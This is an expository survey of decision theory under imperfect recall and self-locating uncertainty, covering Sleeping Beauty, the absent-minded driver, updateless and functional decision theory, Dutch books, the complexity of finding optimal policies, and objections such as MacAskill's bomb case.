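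In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if the agent takes both boxes, the statement "if I take one box, I get nothing" is true, but it is useless for predicting what taking one box would achieve. If the agent finds a proof of this statement and a proof that taking both boxes gets it 1,000 dollars, it will take both boxes, which makes both statements true. Benson-Tilsen calls such statements spurious counterfactuals, and studies how agents of this kind behave when they know too much about themselves. Choosing whole maps does not solve this problem, because the agent still has to know what would happen under the maps it rejects.

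### Green rooms and red rooms

Yudkowsky raised a different question about copies in 2009. A coin toss, or in his version an unknown digit of pi, determines the colours of twenty rooms. After heads, eighteen copies of an agent wake up in green rooms and two in red ones. After tails, the numbers are reversed. The agent cares equally about all the copies.

Someone asks every copy in a green room whether to pay 1 dollar to each copy in a green room and take 3 dollars from each copy in a red room. The bet goes ahead only if all the copies asked say yes.

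| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to copies in green rooms | 18 × $1 = $18 | 2 × $1 = $2 |
| Taken from copies in red rooms | 2 × $3 = $6 | 18 × $3 = $54 |
| Total | +$12 | −$52 |

Before going to sleep, the agent values a policy of saying yes at 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20, so she wants her copies to refuse. But a copy that wakes up in a green room and updates on the room's colour gives heads a probability of 90%. It values the bet at 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60 and says yes.

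The result holds regardless of how the copies feel about each other. In another version, they care only about the number of paperclips. If they say yes, heads creates one paperclip and tails destroys three. The bet is worth −1 paperclip under the prior and +0.6 after updating.

Yudkowsky concluded that an agent who could change how she made decisions would stop updating on evidence of this kind. He worried that if people could not update on what they find themselves observing, they might have to conclude that they were Boltzmann brains, short-lived minds produced by random fluctuations. Dai replied that an agent following UDT would not need to decide whether it was a Boltzmann brain. It would be all its instances at once, and most of the good it could do by choosing well would occur near the ordinary ones.

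A LessWrong user called Psy-Kosh showed that the dilemma doesn't depend on copying. In this version, twenty people each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either eighteen green marbles and two red ones, or two green and eighteen red. Everyone who draws green has to answer the question. Each of them is right to think it 90% likely that most of the marbles are green, yet if all twenty had met beforehand, they would have agreed to say no.

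The calculation after updating goes wrong because it counts a single group payoff once for every person who helps decide it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should take responsibility for only its share of the result. For a copy in a green room, that share would be 1/18 after heads and 1/2 after tails. The copy would then value the bet at 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −2 dollars and refuse. This is the −20 from the original plan divided by ten, the average number of copies in green rooms. The driver's figure of 1.6 at an exit was too high for a similar reason.

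If every copy in a green room made its own bet at the same stakes, saying yes would be right. Heads would bring eighteen gains of $12 and tails would bring two losses of $52, for an average total gain of $56 over the two outcomes. The 90% probability is therefore a good guide to bets that pay once per copy.

Refusing the shared bet also requires coordination. If one person with a green marble is sure that all the others will say yes, her answer decides whether the bet goes ahead, and she expects to gain 5.60 dollars by saying yes. "Everyone says yes" is therefore a stable policy even though it loses 20 dollars on average. A UDT1 agent avoids this when the copies have identical inputs, because its output on "green" applies to all of them. UDT1.1 is needed only when the copies in green rooms can have different inputs, such as different door numbers.

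### Deciding without a probability of being here

In the 2010s Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, developed anthropic decision theory, a general approach to problems like this. An agent first works out which other agents' decisions are linked to her own. She then chooses as if she controlled all the linked decisions, using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds without asking which copy she is. In the green rooms, the decisions of all the copies who have to answer are linked, so she compares an expected loss of 20 dollars with 0 and refuses.

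Armstrong's approach makes the answer depend on what the copies want. In one version of Sleeping Beauty, one copy wakes after heads and two wake after tails, and each copy can pay $x$ for a ticket that is worth 1 after tails. If the copies care about their total winnings, the policy of buying is worth

$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x)=1-\tfrac32x$$

so they buy when the price is below 2/3. If they care about average winnings, the policy is worth $\tfrac12-x$, and they buy only below 1/2. The copies therefore act as if the probability of tails were 2/3 in one case and 1/2 in the other, although they use the same probability for the coin in both.

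Armstrong justifies the links between decisions with what he calls self-confirming linkings, which are beliefs about how the agents' decisions are related that come true if the agents hold them. This works well for the green rooms. In Dai's game, however, two copies who believe that their decisions will match may both choose A, which confirms their belief but costs them 10 dollars each. They need to choose a whole policy, and believing that their decisions are linked doesn't tell them which one.

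Good choices in these problems do not show that updating gives false beliefs. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that methods of updating on one's own existence can be justified regardless of how well they combine with a decision theory. On this view, a copy in a green room can believe heads is 90% likely and still refuse the shared bet. Yudkowsky's dilemma is a stronger argument against using the updated probability in a particular calculation than against believing it.

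### Two academic relatives

Philosophers reached a similar position by thinking about commitment. In 2010, Christopher Meacham examined the defence that standard decision theory is not at fault if it leads an agent to disaster only when she cannot commit herself in advance. He pointed out that a causal decision theorist could use this defence to excuse the poor results of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and he suggested rejecting the defence.

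He also described an alternative called cohesive decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should follow the complete strategy with the highest expected utility, calculated with the probabilities she had before seeing any evidence. She can still revise her beliefs as she learns, but she does not use the revised beliefs to choose. The theory therefore selects a policy in the same sense as UDT1.1, without having to describe the agent as a program.

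If $x$ is the agent's observation, Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (2017) recommends

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[U\mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(x)=a)\big]$$

The theory is updateless because the agent uses her observation only to identify which output she is choosing. But in this formula she chooses one output at a time, as in UDT1, so the formula has the same problem in Dai's game. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent searches over policies, and that this matters in some multi-agent problems.

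The two theories can disagree about what a policy affects. Suppose that an agent who follows cohesive decision theory calculates expected utility causally:

| | Cohesive decision theory, calculated causally | Functional decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent chooses | A complete strategy | One output, or a policy in the preferred version |
| Chooses with updated probabilities | No | No |
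| Newcomb's problem, if the prediction comes after her initial probabilities | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, if the prediction came before she existed | Both boxes | One box |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Pay |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program with a separate origin | Defect | Cooperate |

Where they differ, her choice of strategy would not cause the prediction or the other program's move. If she calculated evidentially, she could treat her strategy as evidence about both and agree with functional decision theory.

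Functional decision theory reaches its additional verdicts by supposing that a mathematical function has an output it does not actually have. Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under such a supposition. McAllister's $M$ also takes these probabilities as given. A causal version of cohesive decision theory can use ordinary facts about causes instead, but it then gives an agent no reason to cooperate with a copy the agent cannot influence.

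## 2000–2026: whether an agent that updates can reach the best policy

An agent who follows cohesive or functional decision theory ignores her updated probabilities when she chooses, but she may not need to. Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver had the same beliefs about his position as Piccione and Rubinstein's, yet he kept to his plan. The drivers differed in whether they thought a choice at one intersection also settled the choice at the other. Philosophers reached the same issue through the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes up without knowing what day it is.

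### Sleeping Beauty

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and in between give her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to the coin having landed heads?

In 2000 the philosopher Adam Elga argued for 1/3. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, so tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday must be equally probable. Now suppose she learned instead that it was Monday. She wakes on Monday in either case, so the researchers could wait until that evening to toss the coin, and a fair coin that has not been tossed has a 1/2 chance of landing heads. Heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday are therefore equally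 probable too, and each of the three possibilities gets 1/3.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty gave heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday, when she already knew that she would wake up with no memory of an earlier waking, so she learns nothing new about the coin by waking up. But if she learns that it is Monday, she rules out one of the tails wakings, and her probability of heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, even if the researchers haven't tossed the coin yet. "Double halfers" avoid this result by keeping the probability at 1/2 after she learns the day, which requires a different rule for updating.

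Philosophers are still debating the puzzle. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty dreams. While dreaming, she gives heads a probability of 1/2. This probability falls below 1/2 when she learns that someone has woken her today. With two further assumptions about her beliefs while dreaming, Ackermans derives a probability of 1/3 for heads.

In other decision trees, the thirder rule gives Piccione and Rubinstein's frequency-based beliefs, which count a path once per visit, and the halfer rule gives their path-based beliefs, which count it only once.

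### One bet and four answers

Suppose that at every waking someone offers Beauty a bet that costs 1 and returns $x$ if the coin landed tails. A policy of always accepting loses 1 after heads and gains $x-1$ twice after tails, so on Sunday it is worth

$$\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12\cdot2(x-1)=x-\tfrac32$$

She should want to accept if $x$ is above 1.5.

When she wakes, her answer depends on her probability of tails and on how many bets she counts. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she counts only the present bet, because accepting it does not cause her to accept another one. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she counts both bets after tails, because accepting now is evidence that she accepts on the other day.

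| | Probability of tails | Bets counted after tails | Expected gain from accepting | Accepts if $x$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder with CDT | 2/3 | 1 | $(2x-3)/3$ | 1.5 |
| Halfer with EDT | 1/2 | 2 | $x-3/2$ | 1.5 |
| Thirder with EDT | 2/3 | 2 | $(4x-5)/3$ | 1.25 |
| Halfer with CDT | 1/2 | 1 | $(x-2)/2$ | 2 |

Beauty has to count the second bet after tails exactly once, either in the probability, as a thirder does, or in the stakes, as an evidential agent does. A thirder who follows EDT counts it twice, so she accepts at $x=1.4$ and loses 0.1 on average. A halfer who follows CDT never counts it, so she refuses at $x=1.8$ and misses an average gain of 0.3.

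In 2010 the philosopher R. A. Briggs argued for a general version of this pairing, in which evidential decision theorists should use a halfer rule and causal decision theorists should use a thirder rule. The argument uses both bets and scoring rules, which reward people for accurate probabilities. We therefore cannot tell from Beauty's betting record what she should believe unless we already know which decision theory she should use.

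### Bets that lose whatever happens

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they are certain to lose. There are several for the Sleeping Beauty problem. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* considers a halfer who can take a bet at each waking that wins 60 dollars after heads and loses 40 after tails. If she counts only the current bet, she expects to gain 10 dollars and accepts. A bookmaker could also sell her a bet on Sunday that loses 70 dollars after heads and wins 72 after tails, so she would lose 10 dollars in all after heads and 8 after tails. A halfer who follows EDT counts the bets at both wakings after tails, a loss of 80 dollars, so she expects to lose 10 and turns down the bet at each waking. The article holds that this does not help Beauty, because she ought to follow CDT.

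Kai Draper and Joel Pust found a Dutch book in 2008 that works against Lewis's halfer under either decision theory. Before offering the second bet, the bookmaker tells her that it is Monday. For example, she might take a bet on Sunday that wins 11 after tails and loses 10 after heads. On Monday she gives heads a probability of 2/3, so she also accepts a bet that wins 9 after heads and loses 12 after tails. She loses 1 either way. EDT doesn't protect her this time because there is only one bet to count on Monday. A double halfer escapes because she still gives heads a probability of 1/2.

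Thirders who follow CDT avoid these losses. Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that this is because the thirder's answer satisfies the standard principles of Bayesian updating when one represents the problem correctly.

Evidential agents face a further difficulty. Suppose a sheet of paper in Beauty's room is red on one day and blue on the other, and a second coin decides which comes first. If she wakes and sees red, she can rule out only the case in which the first coin landed heads and the sheet is blue on Monday. Under the usual halfer rule, the other three combinations of the two coins remain equally probable, so her probability of heads drops to 1/3. Seeing blue would also lower it to 1/3. Briggs counted this sensitivity to irrelevant details as a reason to prefer the thirder rule.

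If her choice when she sees red is no evidence about her choice when she sees blue, she counts one bet and accepts once $x$ reaches 1.5, as she should. But the colours differ only in name, so she may expect to make the same choice for both. She then counts two bets and accepts once $x$ reaches 1.25. At $x=1.4$, a bookmaker can add a Sunday bet that wins 0.95 after heads and loses 0.9 after tails, so that she loses overall whichever way the coin lands.

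Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, presents a Dutch book for a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem and argues that it works against both evidential halfers and evidential thirders. His argument requires that an agent's action can be evidence about the choices she makes with different but "symmetric" information. An evidential agent can resist the argument by denying that her choices are linked in this way, but she would find that hard to believe if she really does reason the same way in both situations.

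### Why the best policy survives updating

The two pairings that gave the right answer for Beauty's bet also work in other decision trees. If an agent already follows a planning-optimal policy, neither pairing gives her a reason to change it.

For CDT with the thirder rule, this follows from a derivative. Let $V$ be the expected utility of a randomised policy under the prior, $\beta(a)$ the probability that it gives to action $a$ at an information set $X$, and $N(X)$ the average number of visits to $X$. Let $C(a)$ be what a causal agent with thirder beliefs expects from doing $a$ on this visit and following her policy everywhere else. As Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, set out,

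$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\beta(a)}=N(X)\,C(a)$$

In Beauty's case, $V=(x-\tfrac32)\,\beta(\text{accept})$. She wakes 1.5 times on average, and a causal thirder values one bet at $(2x-3)/3$. Multiplying these gives $x-\tfrac32$, the coefficient in $V$. A causal thirder therefore has no reason to change a planning-optimal policy, just as the driver had no reason to change his best plan when he considered one exit at a time.

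For EDT with the halfer rule, let $\alpha$ be the lottery over actions that the agent uses on every visit to $X$. Let $P(X)$ be the probability that she reaches $X$ at all, and $E(\alpha)$ her expected payoff once she is there, calculated with halfer beliefs. Then

$$V=R+P(X)\,E(\alpha)$$

where $R$ comes from the paths that miss $X$. What she does at $X$ cannot affect whether she gets there for the first time, so $R$ and $P(X)$ are the same for every $\alpha$. The lottery that looks best to her at $X$ is therefore also the one that would have looked best at the start, given the rest of her policy. This assumes that her choice at $X$ is not evidence about her choices at other information sets, which is the assumption that Conitzer's argument denies.

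Piccione and Rubinstein had worked out much of this mathematics by 1997. Jessica Taylor related the causal result to UDT in 2016, and Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer gave a general account of both pairings in a 2022 working paper.

The driver shows what happens with the other two combinations:

| | Changes only the present choice (CDT) | Changes the choice at both exits (EDT) |
|---|---|---|
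| Thirder beliefs | Drives on with probability 2/3, worth 1.33 at the bar | 0.53, worth 1.28 |
| Halfer beliefs | 0.74, worth 1.32 | 2/3, worth 1.33 |

Unlike Piccione and Rubinstein's own driver, the evidential driver in the table recalculates his beliefs for each policy he considers.

### Stable policies that are not the best

A policy that an agent has no reason to change can still be a bad one. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give an example with three exits. The driver gets 10 if he leaves at the third, 1 if he passes all three, and nothing if he leaves at the first or second. If he drives on with probability $c$, his policy is worth

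$$c^3+10c^2(1-c)$$

The best value of $c$ is 20/27, which gives the driver about 1.83. But a causal driver who always exits has no reason to change, because if he drove on just once, he would expect to leave at the next exit and still get nothing. An evidential driver with halfer beliefs would see that a change applies at every exit, and would switch to 20/27.

An evidential agent can get stuck on a suboptimal policy when there is more than one information set. In an example from the 2023 paper, the agent first chooses left, centre or right. If she goes left, she faces the same choice again but cannot tell that it is the second time. If she goes right, she then chooses X or Y without remembering how she got there. She gets 5 for going left, then right, then choosing X. She gets 1 for going right immediately and then choosing Y, and 0 otherwise.

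| Policy | Value under the prior | Stable under CDT with thirder beliefs | Stable under EDT with halfer beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always centre, then X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Always right, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Left or right with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

If her policy is to go right and choose Y, she gains nothing by adding some chance of going left, because only X earns the 5. She also gains nothing by switching to X, because she never goes left. To do better, she would have to change both at once.

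Tewolde and colleagues state that every planning-optimal policy is stable for the evidential halfer, and that every policy stable for the evidential halfer is also stable for the causal thirder. Neither implication holds in reverse. In trees without absentmindedness, the two kinds of stability coincide.

The evidential halfer chooses much as an agent who follows UDT1 does. Her choice covers every visit with the same information, but she takes the rest of her policy as given, so she can get stuck with a policy that is not the best. UDT1.1 avoids this problem by comparing whole policies. The stability theorems show that an agent who already has the best policy can update without gaining a reason to abandon it, but they don't show how to find that policy.

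### How hard the best policy is to find

For a randomised policy, expected utility is a polynomial in the probabilities of the actions, such as the driver's $4p-3p^2$. Conversely, any given polynomial can be turned into a decision tree. The 2026 paper uses $2x^2y-3xyz$ as an example, with each variable between 0 and 1. In its tree, chance picks one of two branches with equal probability. In one branch the agent answers question $x$ twice and question $y$ once, and gets 4 if every answer is yes. In the other she answers $x$, $y$ and $z$ once each, and gets −6 if every answer is yes. All other outcomes are worth 0. She knows only which question she is currently answering, so if she says yes to the three questions with probabilities $x$, $y$ and $z$, her expected utility is $2x^2y-3xyz$.

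Finding the best policy is hard in general because maximising polynomials is. An agent with perfect recall can find a planning-optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Without perfect recall, the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also yield fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

Finding the best policy can be hard even when the agent is not absentminded. Tewolde and colleagues show this with a standard puzzle, in which the goal is to assign "true" or "false" to each variable so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause lists three variables with a value for each, and is true if at least one variable has its listed value. Chance picks a clause, and the agent has to assign values to its variables one at a time. She remembers only which variable she is being asked about, so her policy has to treat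 that variable the same way in every clause. She gets 1 if the clause is true. A policy can have an expected payoff of 1 only if some assignment makes every clause true, so anyone who could quickly find the best policy could also quickly solve the puzzle.

The stable policies match weaker kinds of solution to the same polynomial:

| Policy | What it is for the polynomial | How hard it is to find |
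|---|---|---|
| Planning-optimal | The highest point | NP-hard |
| Stable under EDT with halfer beliefs | The best lottery at each information set, with the others fixed | No scheme finds close approximations quickly in every case, unless NP = ZPP |
| Stable under CDT with thirder beliefs | A point with no first-order improvement, known as a KKT point | CLS-complete to approximate, under a mild condition |

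ZPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve quickly on average without errors, and few computer scientists expect it to equal NP. CLS contains problems that one can solve by making small improvements until no small change helps, though this may take a very large number of steps. A problem in CLS cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, another equality that most computer scientists doubt. The condition in the last row, which the driver and Beauty both satisfy, is that it is easy to calculate a lower limit on how often the agent visits any information set she can reach.

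The evidential result follows from the case with a single information set, where an evidential halfer's stable policy is always planning-optimal. Finding a stable policy is therefore at least as hard as finding a planning-optimal one.

Tewolde and colleagues ask whether the easier search is a reason to prefer causal stability, at least for some purposes. It is a practical reason for an agent with limited computing power. But the search is easier partly because it may stop at policies such as always leaving at the first exit, so the ease of the search does not make those policies more rational.

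### Searching in practice

The 2026 paper tested how well algorithms handle problems of this kind, using a benchmark of 61 instances generated from three types of problem. In the first type, an AI agent cannot tell whether it is in a simulated test or the real world, or whether it has been tested before. In the second, an agent must identify members of a group under privacy constraints. For example, a medical system looks for suitable blood donors and has to delete what it learned about everyone else. The third type consists of random decision trees.

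Gurobi, a commercial program that looks for the highest point of the polynomial, finished only on tiny instances. The other algorithms looked only for policies that are stable under CDT. Projected gradient descent, the main baseline, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises expected utility fastest, then adjusts the result so that the probabilities still add up to 1. It handled much larger instances than Gurobi.

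Regret matching did even better. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the lottery in use, and then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If the original driver starts with an even chance of driving on, the derivatives of his expected utility are 3 for driving on and 2 for exiting, which average 2.5 under his lottery. Driving on has a total of 0.5 and exiting has −0.5, so he next drives on for certain. Repeating the calculation changes his probability of driving on to 0.25, then 0.73, then 0.66, which is already close to 2/3.

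Tewolde and colleagues found that regret matching and its variants consistently converged faster than gradient descent, typically by many orders of magnitude. The resulting policies were at least as good, and often better. Regret matching also has no step size to tune. However, the researchers built the benchmark themselves, and on the larger instances nobody knows how far the policies fall short of the best. Both methods can get stuck short of the best policy. If the three-exit driver starts by always exiting, both derivatives are zero, so neither method ever changes his policy.

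### Thinking one might be the simulation

In these trees, a policy affects events only through the agent's own actions, but in Newcomb's problem it also affects the prediction. An agent who updates could still follow the best policy there if she thought she might be a simulation run by the predictor. Several writers, including Scott Aaronson, Radford Neal and Taylor, have suggested this since the 2000s.

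Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, begin with an agent who thinks she is equally likely to be the predictor's simulation or the real person. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the opaque box. If she is real, one-boxing costs her 1,000 dollars. A causal agent who cares about the real person's winnings therefore values one-boxing at 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars more than two-boxing.

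A less reliable predictor turns the problem into Sleeping Beauty. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. After heads he fills the box at random, and after tails he simulates the agent and copies her choice, so he is right 75% of the time. The agent chooses once after heads and twice after tails, once in the simulation and once in reality. A thirder gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation, while a halfer gives it 1/4.

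A causal thirder and a causal halfer would both one-box for a million dollars, but they can disagree about smaller prizes. If the prize is $M$ dollars, a policy of one-boxing is worth $0.75M$ and two-boxing is worth $0.25M+1{,}000$, so one-boxing is better if $M$ is above 2,000. A causal thirder compares $M/3$ with two thirds of 1,000 and gets the same threshold. A causal halfer compares $M/4$ with three quarters of 1,000, so it two-boxes for any prize below 3,000 dollars.

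A predictor need not run anything like a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might still identify with the prediction, if behavior is what matters. This is the most questionable step, because someone may be sure she is a person standing in front of two boxes even though a predictor can guess what she will do.

Other dependences are harder to represent. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice and forgets the first choice. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only she defects she gets 5, and if only she cooperates she gets 0. When Dorothea cooperates with probability $p$, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability

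$$F(p)=\tfrac16+2p^2-\tfrac43p^3$$

This would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea before each choice, then copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. There would be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so a thirder assigns probability 1/7 to being the real one.

If Dorothea cooperates with probability $p$, her policy is worth $2-2p+3F(p)^2$ to her. Her best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, which is worth 2.19, and a causal agent with these beliefs has no reason to change it. But always defecting, worth 2.08, is also stable, because if all the other simulations defect, one that cooperates cannot change the majority.

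Cooper and colleagues prove that exact simulations of this kind are possible only when the dependence has a particular polynomial form. If it is merely continuous, they can approximate it with a series of simulation models whose best policies approach best policies for the original problem. If it is differentiable, they can also assign the agent's beliefs directly, using a rule they call generalised generalised thirding. With this rule, every planning-optimal policy is stable under CDT.

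The method can fail when others' behavior changes abruptly with the agent's policy, as when a predictor fills the box only if the agent's probability of one-boxing is at least 0.9. In some of these problems, no reasonable rule for self-locating beliefs makes the best policy stable for a causal agent. The method also assumes that once the policies are fixed, the predictors and other agents that depend on this agent draw their actions independently each time. The researchers show that the method needs this assumption.

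"Best" here is evidential, since a policy is credited with a favourable prediction even if the policy did not cause it. If the predictor read the agent's DNA at birth, a causal planner at any later time would still two-box. Cooper and colleagues therefore change a causal agent's beliefs so that she acts on a plan an evidential agent would make.

### The case for 0.53

Most of these writers assume that the driver should drive on with probability 2/3. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, argue that once he reaches an exit, he should drive on with probability of about 0.53.

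They divide the trip into two periods. In the first, the driver reaches the first exit. In the second, he is either at the second exit or already on the road into the dangerous area. They treat the two periods as equally likely for each destination. If he drives on with probability $p$, he starts with these probabilities:

| Destination | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Motel | $p^2/2$ | $p^2/2$ |
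| Home | $p(1-p)/2$ | $p(1-p)/2$ |
| Dangerous area | $(1-p)/2$ | $(1-p)/2$ |

When he sees an exit, he can rule out the bottom right cell, because he would have left the highway by then. The other five add up to $(1+p)/2$. Dividing by this total gives the motel a probability of $2p^2/(1+p)$ and home a probability of $2p(1-p)/(1+p)$. With payoffs of 1 and 4, his expected payoff is

$$\frac{2p^2+8p(1-p)}{1+p}=\frac{8p-6p^2}{1+p}$$

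Its derivative is zero when $8-12p-6p^2=0$, so $p=\sqrt{7/3}-1$, or about 0.53.

A commenter on Dai's post had derived the same formula in 2009 and explained that it counts the payoff of a trip twice if the trip includes two exits. Schwarz found in a 2015 paper on the driver that thirder beliefs and EDT together also give this formula. Milano and Perea acknowledge the match but say that their reasoning does not depend on EDT. Yet their driver lets $p$ vary for both exits at once, including one he may already have passed, as an evidential agent would.

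They defend the answer with a theorem about certain losses. Someone offers the driver one bet at the bar and another at every exit, both on whether he gets past the first exit. Let $s$ be his probability of this at the bar and $t$ his probability at an exit. No such pair of bets can both attract him and guarantee a loss if and only if

$$\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{2s}{1-s}$$

The theorem is correct, but its condition concerns the driver's beliefs, and many policies satisfy it. If he drives on with probability 2/3 and updates as Milano and Perea recommend, then $s=2/3$ and $t=4/5$. Both sides of the condition equal 4, so he is just as safe from these bets as a driver who drives on with probability 0.53.

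Milano and Perea claim more narrowly that only their solution is both safe from such bets and optimal at an exit. However, they use different assumptions for the two parts of this claim. When the driver values a bet at an exit, he counts only that bet, because he has no control over the other one, but when he chooses $p$, he treats his choice as fixing what happens at both exits.

If he also counted both bets, he could face a certain loss. Suppose he uses 0.53, so his probability of having got past the first exit, or of doing so, is about 0.69 when he sees an exit. He takes these bets:

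| | Gets past the first exit | Turns off at the first exit | His expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet at the bar | −22 | +38 | 6.3 |
| Bet at each exit | +10, twice | −40, once | 1.4 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | |

If instead he counted only the present exit when choosing $p$, he would be Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver and settle on 2/3.

Milano and Perea's model also gives 2/3 if the driver updates by imaging. When he rules out the bottom right cell, he moves its probability to the first period of the same trip instead of spreading it over all the remaining cells, so each destination stays as probable as it was at the bar. Milano and Perea reject imaging because it exposes him to a guaranteed loss. But he faces that loss only if he counts the bets one at a time. Imaging is a halfer's way of updating, which is safe when he counts both bets together.

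They also argue that a driver is not inconsistent if he plans on 2/3 at the bar and prefers 0.53 at an exit, because by then he has learned that he is not yet on the road into the dangerous area. They add that he need not defer at the bar to the beliefs he will have later. People normally expect their future beliefs to be better informed, but that principle can fail when they will not know which moment has arrived, and the driver won't know when he is at the first exit.

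This explains why his beliefs can change predictably without a mistake, but not why he should change his plan. The walker also learned something when she heard the forecast, but her best plan already covered what to do after hearing it. The driver's plan likewise applies only when he sees an exit, and he chose it knowing exactly what he would learn there.

Their other model avoids the conflict by changing the problem. The driver may fail to notice one or both exits, and he drives past any he misses. His plan does not affect which exits he notices. Let $m$ be the probability that he misses only the first exit and $b$ the probability that he misses both. A plan to leave is worth $4m+b$, and a plan to drive on is worth 1. When he notices an exit, he knows he does not miss both, so leaving is now worth $4m/(1-b)$. This is above 1 exactly when $4m+b$ is, so he keeps his plan. All three agreement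 conditions hold in this version because he makes at most one choice that affects where he ends up.

In the original problem, Milano and Perea conclude that the driver cannot rationally commit himself at the bar to either 2/3 or 0.53, because he would regret 2/3 at an exit and 0.53 looks worse from the bar. They allow that he should pick 2/3 if he has to choose at the bar and cannot change his choice later. By his own calculation at the bar, being unable to change it would raise his expected payoff by about 0.06. Strotz's wine owner could also gain by binding herself, but she expected her preferences to change, while the driver's preferences stay the same throughout the trip.

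## 2010–2026: objections to updatelessness and the replies

The absent-minded driver calculates at an exit that he gives up 0.2 in expected payoff by keeping to the plan he made at the bar. Critics of UDT and related theories have looked for cases in which an agent who keeps to the best plan loses far more and knows exactly what she is losing.

### A bomb in the left box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) imagines an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to find out which box she would take, and put the bomb in the left box if and only if he expected her to take the right one. His predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. He left a note explaining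 that he had expected her to take the right box and so had put the bomb in the left. She is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict her choices again.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying, but an agent who follows functional decision theory takes the left box and burns. To see why, suppose the predictor considered what she would do on seeing a bomb, and burning to death is as bad for her as losing $L$ dollars.

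| What she does on seeing a bomb | If the predictor is right | If he is wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the right box | She sees a bomb and pays $100 | She finds the left box empty and pays nothing | Almost $100 |
| Takes the left box | She finds the left box empty and pays nothing | She sees a bomb and burns | $10^{-24}L$ |

Under the prior, a policy of taking the left box is better as long as $L$ is below about $10^{26}$ dollars.

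MacAskill objects that this violates his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. The principle applies to cases of certainty the consequentialist idea that only what is still possible should affect a choice. Dai had openly rejected consequentialism in 2009, so his supporters do not contradict themselves by rejecting Guaranteed Payoffs, but the bomb case shows how much they may have to give up.

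MacAskill's description doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. A commenter pointed out that if she sees an empty left box, she takes it, and the predictor leaves the real box empty. A real agent who then sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. Because the predictor did not simulate her response to a bomb, UDT also recommends the right box. The objection requires a predictor who asks what she would do if she saw the bomb.

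Abram Demski, who researches updateless theories, replied in the comments on MacAskill's critique. He compared the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. The comparison supports the policy, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do once she sees the bomb. By the time the gambler complains, he has already lost, but she can still save her life for 100 dollars. She is more like a gambler who has lost but can walk away without paying, knowing that nobody will ever come after him.

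Demski also held that anyone stating a decision problem should explain how agents predictably come to face it. If $10^{24}$ agents with a policy of taking the left box went through the predictor's procedure, about one would burn and the rest would each save 100 dollars. But MacAskill's agent is alone, and the others are only possibilities. If the story left out the predictor and offered her a choice between a bomb and a fee of 100 dollars, nobody would advise her to take the bomb. The two sides disagree about whether the way she came to face the boxes still matters once she is in front of them.

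### Paying a blackmailer one dollar

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) gives an example with lower stakes. A man has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public, and he can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and nothing like this will ever happen again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz calls this insane, because the man has already received the threat and refusing cannot change that.

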